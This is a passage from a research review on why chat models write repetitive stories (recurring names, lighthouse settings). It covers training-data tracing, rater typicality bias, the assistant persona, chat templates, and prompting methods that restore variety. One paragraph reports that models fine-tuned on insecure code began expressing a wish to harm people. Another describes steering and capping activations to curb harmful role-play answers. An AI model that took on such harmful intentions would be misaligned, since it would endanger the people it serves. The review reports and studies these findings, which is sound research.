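*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and its trillions of training tokens in about 4.5 seconds. In a story written in the style of Tolkien, it matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the output. The same phrase may occur in many documents, and the model might have written it without any one of them. Influence functions, which estimate each training example's effect from the model's gradients, come closer to measuring causes but require too much computation to run on so much text.

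A developer with access to its own training runs can trace a repeated element further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) does this for a verbal habit rather than a story pattern. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to favor the answers with those words.

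That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become examples for further training. The post gives no results from a model trained without the reward, so this trace also lacks the final test. But the post compares rewards for otherwise similar answers, which is much better evidence of amplification than how often a word appears in the data.

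Olmo 3's open-ended chat training would allow a similar comparison, because its judge, Qwen3 32B, is a public model. Researchers could have Qwen3 32B score matched stories with and without a lighthouse. The loop may also run between different companies' models. Other chat models generated most of Olmo 3's training answers, so researchers who trace the lighthouse to those answers would still have to explain where those models got it.

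### Suppressing a favorite name

Deleting the lighthouse stories might also leave the model with some other favorite. The closest evidence comes from character names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models, counting the reasoning and image-reading modes of some models separately. Each story had to include five given pictures or words in a fixed order. For each model they measured how often two characters drawn at random share a name. If name i belongs to c_i of the N named characters, this probability, which they call the Slop Ratio, is

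SR = Σ c_i (c_i − 1) / [N (N − 1)]

If four of ten characters are called Elias and the other six all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 12/90, or 0.13. The models averaged 0.073, about what 14 equally common names would give.

Their most common names partly match those in Hamilton and Mimno's stories. Gemini again used Elias most often, although the prompts were different. But Gemma's most common name was Tiber, which it used almost only in English. On average, the 50 most common names in one language overlapped little with those in another. A single set of shared documents is unlikely to explain so many separate naming patterns.

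In one experiment, Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of the 20 names it used most often and told it not to use them. The table shows the most common names before and after this instruction, and how many characters had each one in about 200 stories.

| Model | Before | SR | After the ban | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | 0.188 | Zorion, Thalric (19 each) | 0.022 |
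| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | 0.151 | Zog (30) | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | 0.091 | Hemlock (44) | 0.030 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | 0.032 | Veyra (42) | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abenteurer (4) | 0.028 | Zorvath (78) | 0.081 |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because suppressing some names makes others more frequent, and write that the new names are just as concentrated. Their averages show a weaker effect. Excluding Llama, which seldom names characters unless a prompt draws attention to names, the part of the ratio due to new names rose from 0.002 to 0.014, while the part due to the previously common names fell from 0.070 to 0.002. The ban therefore removed more than three quarters of the repetition and moved some of the rest to new names. It also made the names stranger. In English, the share of characters with a name found in official birth records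 fell from 52 to 20 percent.

A ban in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect can only suggest what different training data would do. The study also included a closer test, a version of Gemma that other researchers had fine-tuned to avoid overused names and phrases. Its ratio was about half that of ordinary Gemma (0.044 against 0.091). Elara, ordinary Gemma's second most common name, dropped out of the top three and Flora entered it, while Tiber stayed first. If story settings behave like names, the training documents may determine which setting a model uses most, while its tendency to settle on a few comes from something else in the training.

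It worked better to have the model write the story with placeholder names and then propose five sets of names, each with a probability. Drawing a set according to these probabilities cut the ratio by 89 percent, and also rejecting names that had already become frequent cut it by 95 percent. The plots did not necessarily become more varied. Without pictures or words to include, the models wrote stories that were more alike, and telling them to avoid clichéd names made almost no difference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not test the placeholder method under those conditions.

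## Evidence that raters prefer familiar text

Chat models may settle on a few kinds of story because the people who rate their answers prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes this explanation, calls the preference typicality bias, and measures a text's familiarity by the probability a base model assigns to it. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and trust statements more when they are easy to read.

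If raters prefer familiar text, a reward model that reproduced their preferences perfectly would still pass on that bias. Collecting more comparisons would not remove it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that SFT brings a model's diversity closer to that of its data as the number of examples grows, but they note that a bias in the preferences themselves persists however large the data set is.

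### Preferences among equally correct answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public data set in which human raters scored answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, so a difference in accuracy could not explain why one answer seemed more helpful. Two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token. The researchers then estimated α in

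r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

where r is the reward implied by the raters' choices, r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias.

The estimate was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The bias is moderate, in that raters would find an answer that is more typical by one standard deviation, or about 0.6 natural-log units per token, more helpful than the other about 59 percent of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

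Some of this effect may come from raters preferring clarity or completeness rather than familiarity. Equally correct answers can differ in both, and clear, grammatical text is usually easier to predict. Length could also contribute, since raters may like longer answers for their detail. Longer answers also tend to look more typical on average because later tokens are easier to predict. The regression on the matched pairs does not adjust for length.

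Zhang and colleagues also drew 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference data sets and counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one under five smaller base models. The rates ranged from 51.6 to 61.7 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. The paper describes an excess of 4 to 12 points, but its own chart includes smaller ones. The lowest rates, 51.6 to 56.4 percent, came from human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so its rates of 57.5 to 60.2 percent are not direct evidence of what people prefer. The pairs from these four data sets were not matched for correctness, so they are weaker evidence than the main test, and none of the five data sets is a collection of fiction.

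### From a moderate bias to a narrow model

The optimum of preference optimization gives each answer its reference probability times exp(r/β). With the biased reward, the exponential splits into exp(r_true/β) and exp((α/β) ln p_ref), and the second factor is simply p_ref raised to the power α/β. The optimum is therefore proportional to

p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If raters have no bias (α = 0), the power is 1 and equally good stories keep their original ratios. Any positive α makes the common stories even more common.

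Suppose a reference model writes three equally good stories 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and raising the shares to that power and rescaling them gives about 95, 4 and 0.4 percent. The effective number of stories falls from 2.8 to 1.2. The rarest story would need a quality advantage of (α + β) ln 2.5, or about 0.55, to become as likely as the most common one, compared with 0.09 if raters were unbiased. This sharpening could explain why models from different companies converge, provided their base models assign high probability to the same stories.

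For a story of 500 tokens, however, the measured α gives a power of 1.01, not 6. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability of the text. The average is the total divided by 500, so α also has to be divided by 500. With a power of 1.01, the three stories keep almost exactly their original shares.

A bias per token could still have a large effect on prose. If one story is more predictable than another by 0.6 units per token, it would gain 0.3 in reward, which at β = 0.1 would multiply its probability relative to the other by about 20. The bias would favor smooth, conventional sentences, but not a lighthouse over a farm if the sentences about both were equally smooth. Raters may also like familiar plots, but measuring that would require the probabilities of plots instead of tokens.

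If raters' choices favor predictable prose, stories should become more predictable when preference optimization begins. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this in OLMo 2 7B and in Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. They had each checkpoint write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then used the other lineage's base model to score the stories' surprise per token. After SFT, surprise was 9.2 percent below the base level in OLMo 2 and 24.9 percent below it in Zephyr. After DPO, the gaps were 7.0 and 24.0 percent. The stories became more predictable at SFT and, if anything, slightly less so at DPO, a pattern that typicality bias in the preference data would not produce.

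DPO made the stories more typical of the model family that produced them. OLMo 2's finished model predicted the SFT stories better than its base model did by 0.12 units per token, and the DPO stories better by 0.57. The finished model had written neither set. Preference optimization seems to have moved the writing toward habits specific to the trained model, not toward text to which base models in general assign high probability.

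### Readers of fiction

Fiction readers' preference for familiar text seems to depend on their training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by human writers and AI models. When the models worked only from a prompt, the MFA-trained readers favored the human writing about eightfold on quality. General readers tended to prefer the AI excerpts, choosing them in 50 to 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

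The MFA-trained readers agreed moderately about quality (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the general readers hardly agreed (0.08). A reward model fitted to general readers could learn only their shared tastes, which may be little more than a preference for clear, conventional prose.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split. Experts judged the human excerpt better written 82.7 percent of the time, while lay readers did so about 44 percent of the time. However, both groups preferred the AI excerpts once the models had been fine-tuned on a particular author's books. The experts had apparently disliked the assistants' usual style rather than machine writing in general. In the earlier studies that *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares, average readers preferred AI writing to human writing, and literary experts preferred human writing.

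None of these comparisons measured how predictable the excerpts were. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) measured the predictability of published novels using perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. Bestsellers and books rated highly by readers on Goodreads were more predictable than average, while canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates were the least predictable. This fits the idea that lay readers prefer familiar text, although genre and marketing also affect which books sell and who rates them.

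Professional writers may have the opposite bias, toward unfamiliar text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 of them judged phrases in passages from *The New Yorker* and in passages that AI models wrote from summaries of the same stories. A phrase counted as more novel the less probable it was given the word sequences in OLMo's training text. The odds that a writer judged a phrase creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of novelty. But a phrase also had to make sense and suit its context to count as creative, and about 91 percent of judgments on the most novel quarter of phrases were "not creative". The writers were judging creativity, so they might still have preferred a plainer passage overall.

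Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that people like text about as predictable as human language usually is and dislike text that is much more or much less so. Quality ratings from several tasks gave this proposal preliminary support. In the typicality formula, appeal always rises with probability, so the formula may exaggerate the bias among texts that are already very predictable.

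In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), readers' ratings of surprise in mystery stories had almost no correlation with enjoyment (0.06) and a slightly negative correlation with how fair the story seemed (−0.13).

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) provides 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories with human preference labels, which researchers could use to test directly whether raters prefer familiar text in fiction. A base model could score both stories in each pair to estimate α, as was done with HelpSteer. Matching the stories for quality would be hard because they have no correctness score. Nobody appears to have run this test.

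### The difficulty with Elias

Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain why the chat models favor names like Elias, which is rare in human writing. Readers who like familiar text should prefer familiar names. The table gives the rates per million words that Hamilton and Mimno found in contemporary novels, fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training web data, stories in its post-training data and stories written by the four chat models.

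| Word | Novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training stories | Chat models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

A bias toward probable text should make rare words rarer. If the bias raises each probability to the power of 6, a name that starts out one tenth as common as another would end up one millionth as common.

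One reply is that typicality depends on the prompt. "Once upon a time" is rare in English overall but common at the start of a fairy tale. Similarly, a base model asked to begin a story with no further detail might assign a fairly high probability to an old keeper called Elias. The counts in the table are averages over all kinds of fiction, so they cannot rule this out. A better test would give a base model a story opening that specifies no details and measure how often it continues with these words.

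Another reply is that preference optimization starts from the SFT model, which has already learned from chatbot stories. The name "Elias" is about 13 times as frequent in the post-training stories as in the pre-training fiction, and "Elara" is about 90 times as frequent. This exposure explains the setting much less well than the names, since "lighthouse" is only about twice as frequent and "keeper" is less frequent.

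Appealing to the SFT model also weakens the role of human taste. Raters know ordinary books and websites, not a developer's SFT data, so a name common only in that data should not seem familiar to them unless they have read many chatbot stories. If the base model represents what raters find familiar, the optimum is proportional to

p_SFT(y) × p_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The SFT model may favor Elias, but the raters' bias then favors whatever is common in ordinary text and works against him.

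The differences between models raise the same problem. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite typicality bias as a cause of repeated names but did not test it. The names the models used most often differed between models and between languages. If people generally prefer familiar names, that preference should have pushed the models toward the same common ones. The results fit better with the idea that what counts as typical is specific to each model.

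The post-training counts do not show whether raters liked stories about Elias, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer in each preference pair.

### Automated judges and reward models

A name that is unfamiliar to people may be familiar to a model trained on chatbot stories. This matters because language models now supply many of the preference labels, and several studies have found that models favor predictable text when they act as judges. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favored predictable summaries more than expert annotators did. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar bias, relative to human scores, in judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), nearly all the judges gave higher scores to answers they found easier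 to predict, whether or not the judges had written those answers.

Reward models can have the same tendency even when people supplied the labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten of them on single words and found that many scored common words higher, even after adjusting for how positive the words were. The paper suggests that the base model's word frequencies influence the reward. For whole answers, *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that similarity to a particular model's style accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4 to 16 percent for some models. With a weak KL penalty, even small differences in reward can have large effects on the trained model.

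Automated raters may also have biases that people lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of superficial features correlated positively with trained models' preferences (0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models are poor at predicting which stories people prefer. A language model trained with such a reward model could therefore converge on stories that human readers would not choose.

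Post-training might create the bias in judges or preserve it from the base model. To find out, Nik Khah and Bahreini also had each of their checkpoints judge 200 pairs of stories from the other lineage. They recorded the probability the judge gave each story of being the better one, averaged it over both orders of presentation, and estimated how it changed with predictability when length was held equal.

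The OLMo 2 judges slightly favored predictable stories, by 5.7 percentage points per natural-log unit of surprise in the base model and 6.9 points in the finished model. The Zephyr judges favored less predictable stories, by 2.4 points in the base model and 7.6 after DPO. The stories in an average pair differed by only 0.3 to 0.4 units, so the preferences on such a pair were under three points. Only the OLMo 2 base model's preference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Training had little detectable effect, but ten prompts are too few to rule out a shift toward predictable stories of up to 2.7 points on an average pair. Larger judges, such as those developers use to label preference data, might behave differently.

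Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was more creative, both base models reliably chose a story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained judges did. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. All the judges reliably chose the story when asked which text was better, so the wording of the question can determine whether a small judge prefers a story to scrambled words.

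## Tests of the assistant persona and the chat format

The third explanation is that a chat model writes every story as the same even-tempered assistant. A base model learns from text by novelists, schoolchildren, advertisers and forum users, and it continues each text in the style of whoever seems to have started it. If post-training replaces these writers with one, stories could become more alike even if raters did not prefer familiar text.

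### One author in place of many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, sets out the theory behind this explanation. Predicting a text well requires some model of the person who wrote it, so pre-training teaches the network to simulate many people and fictional characters. Post-training then uses conversations between a user and an assistant. Each example is evidence about the assistant, and makes the network more likely to simulate the kinds of character who would have given that answer. For instance, models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people, as a malicious programmer might. Marks and colleagues do not apply the theory to variety in fiction, and they are unsure how much of a chat model's behavior it explains.

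nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, makes a more literary argument about the same character. A commenter on *the void* summarizes its core idea: developers built the assistant from a highly underspecified starting point, and what people say about language models partly filled it in. An author with no home town, family or grudges has little to draw on, so such a character might well write generic stories. The idea could also explain why rival companies' models converge, since they can all learn from descriptions of earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues likewise think that such descriptions influence current assistants.

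The loss of other authors can account for only part of the narrowing. If Y is a story and A its author, the entropy of the stories splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | A) + I(Y; A)

The first part is the average entropy of one author's stories, and the second measures how much the authors differ. Suppose a base model can write as 100 equally likely authors, each with 20 equally likely stories that nobody else tells. The entropy of these 2,000 stories is 7.6, of which 3.0 comes from variety within each author's work and 4.6 from differences between authors. If the model settles on one author, it loses the 4.6 but can still write 20 stories. A persona can therefore explain why half of all stories contain a lighthouse only if that author often writes about lighthouses. The theory doesn't require this, since a helpful assistant could also be a versatile writer.

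The persona explanation makes four predictions. If example answers teach the persona, SFT alone should narrow the voice. Removing the chat template, which marks the text as the assistant's, should restore some variety. The same voice should appear in every genre. Moving a model away from the assistant persona should widen its style.

### Instruction tuning alone

In an early study, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) compared three OpenAI models with increasing amounts of post-training. Hamilton collected 4,374 stories and looked for their implied authors, the writers a reader would infer from the texts. The prompts varied the author's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, the intended reader, and the type of story. The oldest model, davinci-instruct-beta, had only instruction tuning. Text-davinci-003 also had RLHF, and gpt-3.5-turbo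 had further training for conversation.

A program then grouped the stories by shared vocabulary. Most stories from the two older models didn't fit into any coherent group. Those from gpt-3.5-turbo formed many specific groups, including one marked by the words "kofi, tree, village, man". Names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred in its stories even when the requested author changed. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to write as different authors, and suspected that too much alignment training was the cause.

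These results don't support the first prediction, because the repetition appeared in the conversational model and not in the one with instruction tuning alone. But they are weak evidence about voice, because shared vocabulary mostly reflects content and a rambling story may not fit any group. The study also didn't include a base model, so it couldn't show whether instruction tuning had already removed some of the authors.

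*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also points to a stage after SFT. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally for each token) that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens that trait in the output. Vectors taken from early in pre-training still worked on the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model, so post-training did not create these traits from nothing. DPO suppressed the traits most, SFT's effect varied by trait, and RLVR added little.

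If selecting the assistant means suppressing other characters, then most of the selection happened during DPO. This would fit the sharp loss of variety that two of the fiction studies found at that stage. However, the paper's results are about traits, and a model can lose its malicious traits and still imitate many authors.

### Removing the chat template

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested the second prediction on five chat models. They sent each model the same requests both inside its full chat template and as bare text. For the story tasks, they drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt.

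Without the template, the distance rose by 18 to 37 percent on prompts from the Reddit writing forum and by 29 to 122 percent on two sets of very short stories. The nine tasks also included factual questions and book recommendations, and the bare prompt gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When the researchers requested a random news item 1,024 times, the bare prompt produced headlines about sports, health, politics and other subjects, while the templated prompt produced mostly science headlines.

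One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had gone through SFT but no later stage. The template reduced its variety too, so this effect does not depend on preference optimization. But its forum stories were more varied with the template (0.52) than any other model's were without it (0.48 at most). The models differ in base model, data and training stage, but the template is not the main reason their variety differs.

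A larger distance can also mean that the model has stopped writing stories. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook's data file. This matters for Yun and colleagues' second experiment, in which they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on Tulu 3's SFT data, once with a chat template and once without. The table gives the embedding distance for stories and the score on an instruction-following test. The base model scored 18.0 percent on that test.

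| Chat template used | Forum prompts | Short stories, first set | Short stories, second set | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and in the prompt | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 | 30.9% |
| In training only | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 | 16.5% |
| In neither | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 31.4% |

When the researchers removed the template only from the prompt, variety rose but instruction following fell slightly below the base model's level. The model apparently stopped applying much of what it had learned in SFT, including how to follow instructions, which probably explains some of the added variety.

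The model trained without a template is a better test, because it followed instructions as well as the first model and was trained on the same example answers. If those answers alone taught a narrow character, the two models should write equally narrow stories. They nearly did on the short stories, where the distances were only 9 and 4 percent higher without the template. But the distance was 24 percent higher on the forum prompts, so the format had an effect of its own. Yun and colleagues say this model is on par with the second row of the table, but among the story tasks that is true only for the forum prompts.

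They also changed the template in steps on three of the chat models. Replacing its special tokens with meaningless ones restored only a little variety. Plain labels for the user and the assistant restored more, but the answers were still much less varied than those to a bare request. The loss therefore does not depend on the exact tokens used in training. These tests can't rule out the persona as a cause, though, because the altered prompts still looked like conversations, and the one for Qwen still told the model that it was a helpful assistant.

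In a test with one Llama model, asking for creativity inside the chat template recovered only 9 to 18 percent of the difference between templated and bare prompts on the three story tasks.

Peeperkorn and colleagues found that plain text doesn't fully restore a base model's range either. Marks and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which they call persona leakage. Post-training may strengthen the assistant's traits in all the text a model writes, even outside the assistant's replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Similar leakage might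 give a story the assistant's calm manner even when nobody has asked the assistant to write it.

### One voice across genres

If a model writes everything as the same assistant character, its crime stories, news reports and essays should share a style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares model and human writing in many genres. It places each text on several dimensions of style, including how narrative it is. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts best overall.

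In a comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its instruction-tuned version, informational genres stayed roughly where they had been, while fiction, which usually lies at the opposite end, became even more skewed. A single voice should have drawn the genres together, so it is hard to explain this result that way. But in another comparison, an instruction-tuned model failed completely on some texts, which all had nearly the same values on two dimensions.

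*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents English and Czech texts that models wrote as continuations of human ones, summarizes the benchmark's results. Base models generally did better than instruction-tuned ones, but each model's style shifted differently from genre to genre, and there was "no single 'AI language'". The human openings may have helped keep the genres distinct, since they gave each model a voice to continue, which a bare request for a story does not.

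But human openings do not always preserve the differences. Li and colleagues' three groups of stories had them and still became more alike. So the shared voice may be easier to find when comparing kinds of fiction than when comparing fiction with other writing.

### Moving a model away from the assistant

The fourth prediction requires a way to change the character without changing the prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed one for three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including consultant, editor, ghost and bard, and had it answer the same 240 questions in every role. After discarding answers that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations from a middle layer of the network to get a vector m_r for each role r. They did the same for the default assistant, m_0. The Assistant Axis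 is the difference

v = m_0 − (average of m_r over all roles)

They also used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles varied most. The main direction was close to the axis in all three models. The default assistant was at one end, near evaluators and consultants, while tricksters, ghosts and bards were toward the other. In Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was among the five roles least similar to the assistant.

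The axis partly predates post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's answers through Gemma's base model, the main direction was almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. They also added the chat models' axis to the activations of a Gemma and a Llama base model and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions more often described the speaker as a therapist or consultant and less often mentioned religious or spiritual purposes. Llama's completions also described the speaker less often as creative, curious or open-minded. This hints at a conflict between the assistant persona and creative writing, but the test covered only how speakers described themselves.

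Pushing the chat models in the opposite direction made them take on other roles more completely. When told to play an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer, but after a moderate push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma shift to mystical, poetic prose.

The axis therefore affects style, as the persona explanation predicts. These results do not show whether moving along it widens a model's range, since a model could shift to a mystical style and then use that style in every answer. Lu and colleagues did not measure how much the answers differed, and their prompts were questions such as "Who are you?" rather than requests for stories.

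In their simulated conversations, the model mostly stayed near the assistant's end of the axis when it discussed writing or was asked to edit. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, moved it away. The prompt "Write a story" doesn't specify a voice, so the model may write the story as the assistant.

Assigning characters in the prompt is a cruder way to change a model's output, and it appears to increase variety across a group of texts. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), a study of people and AI systems producing stories and research hypotheses together, reports that a large Qwen model contributed to more varied work on average with assigned personas than without them, in all five ways of organizing the collaboration. The sessions with personas also mixed different models, so the personas may not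 explain the whole gain. Different personas also put different details into the prompts, which can make stories differ even when the voice stays the same. In Hamilton's study, however, GPT-3.5-turbo repeated itself even with such details.

### Character or familiar format

The assistant persona fits the evidence on tone better than the evidence on recurring settings and names. An even-tempered assistant might write calm prose, avoid quarrels between characters and end stories happily. The persona doesn't clearly explain why so many stories feature a lighthouse. A lighthouse keeper patiently serves others, as an assistant does, but so does a nurse or a ferryman. The persona also doesn't explain why Gemini favors the name Elias and GPT favors Mara. Saying that each company's assistant has its own tastes would only restate the pattern.

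The chat format could also narrow stories without any effect from the assistant persona. During SFT, a model sees the same markers before every example answer and may learn that a small set of openings follows them. Yun and colleagues found that the template lowered next-token entropy early in the answer. This fits both explanations equally well, since an assistant character may also tend to begin in only a few ways.

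Research on model internals has not yet separated the assistant persona from the chat format. Marks and colleagues note that some internal features exist only in post-trained models, including features for specific chat-template tokens. A comment in *Jan's Shortform* cites research in which features that responded to descriptions of reward-model biases also responded to conversation formatting. The commenter takes this as evidence that models represent the assistant as a character. If so, the format may activate the character, and removing the template would weaken both at once.

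No published experiment appears to have varied the character and the format independently while measuring the variety of stories. Lu and colleagues' tools would make this possible. Their method of activation capping holds a model near the assistant by changing its activations h to

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises the position to τ if it falls below that limit and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability, none of which involved fiction.

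Researchers could keep the chat template and steer the model away from the assistant persona, then remove the template and cap the model at the persona's usual position. If stories became more varied only in the first case, the persona would be the better explanation for the narrow range, and if only in the second, the chat format would be. Researchers would also have to check that the stories were still coherent.

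## Whether the variety is lost or suppressed

A chat model that keeps telling the same story may have lost the ability to tell others, or it may still be able to tell them but seldom do so. One way to find out is to see what restores the variety. Researchers have tried new prompts, different ways of sampling from the model's probabilities, mixing in the base model, and further training. If a new prompt or sampling setting works, the chat model's weights must have still held the variety. Mixing and further training add another model's probabilities or new examples, so their success doesn't show what the chat model had kept. Even a new prompt is good evidence only if it doesn't supply ideas itself, as a request for a story about a bear who works as a tax accountant would.

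### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the narrowing to typicality bias, also propose a prompt to counter it. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with an estimate of its probability. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most probable reply to any prompt, so it tells the same joke each time it is asked for one about coffee. If it is asked for five, the most probable reply is a list, and lists of jokes in the training text seldom repeat a joke. Asking for probabilities should bring the list closer to the spread of answers the model learned in pre-training.

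A test with US state names fits this account. Requests for a single state produced California about 95 percent of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead gave states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a public collection of pre-training text.

Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing with 100 prompts for each of three tasks: continuing a poem, continuing a story and writing a joke. They collected 30 answers to every prompt from nine models for the poems and stories and ten for the jokes. The table gives the averages. Diversity is the mean embedding distance as a percentage, and another language model scored quality.

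| Request | Poem diversity | Story diversity | Joke diversity | Poem quality | Story quality | Joke quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 84.0 |
| One answer, then another in the same conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 60.3 | 84.2 |
| Plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 61.2 | 56.9 | 82.8 |
| List of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 56.5 | 82.8 |
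| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 57.4 | 83.0 |

Asking for the list with probabilities raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 for stories and about 2 for poems and jokes. Quality fell by about one point for poems and jokes and nearly three for stories. The drop for stories varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 50.1 to 43.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones. Reasoning before the list increased diversity further and recovered some of the quality.

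Much of the benefit comes from asking for a list. A list without probabilities gave 59 percent of the gain for stories, 66 percent for poems and 89 percent for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. On simple questions with up to 50 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 89.8 percent with a plain request and 84.3 percent when the request also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, the request with probabilities did slightly better, at 89.8 percent against 88.6 percent.

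Lists may be more varied partly because the model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. This can't be the whole explanation, because asking for another answer in the same conversation offers the same advantage but helped less than lists did with poems and stories. The chat model wrote all these texts without help from another model, so it must have kept more variety than single requests reveal.

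### Recovery after each training stage

Zhang and colleagues also ran the poem task on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 checkpoints. The base model's diversity was 45.4 percent. When asked for one poem at a time, the SFT checkpoint scored 20.8 percent and the DPO checkpoint 10.8 percent. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed around 30 percent after every stage.

DPO thus halved the variety of poems requested one at a time but hardly affected the variety of those requested in a list. In this lineage, DPO seems to have mostly suppressed variety rather than eliminated it. The gap between 45 and 30 percent was already there after SFT, and none of the prompts closed it. That gap may be a real loss, or off-topic poems may have raised the base model's score.

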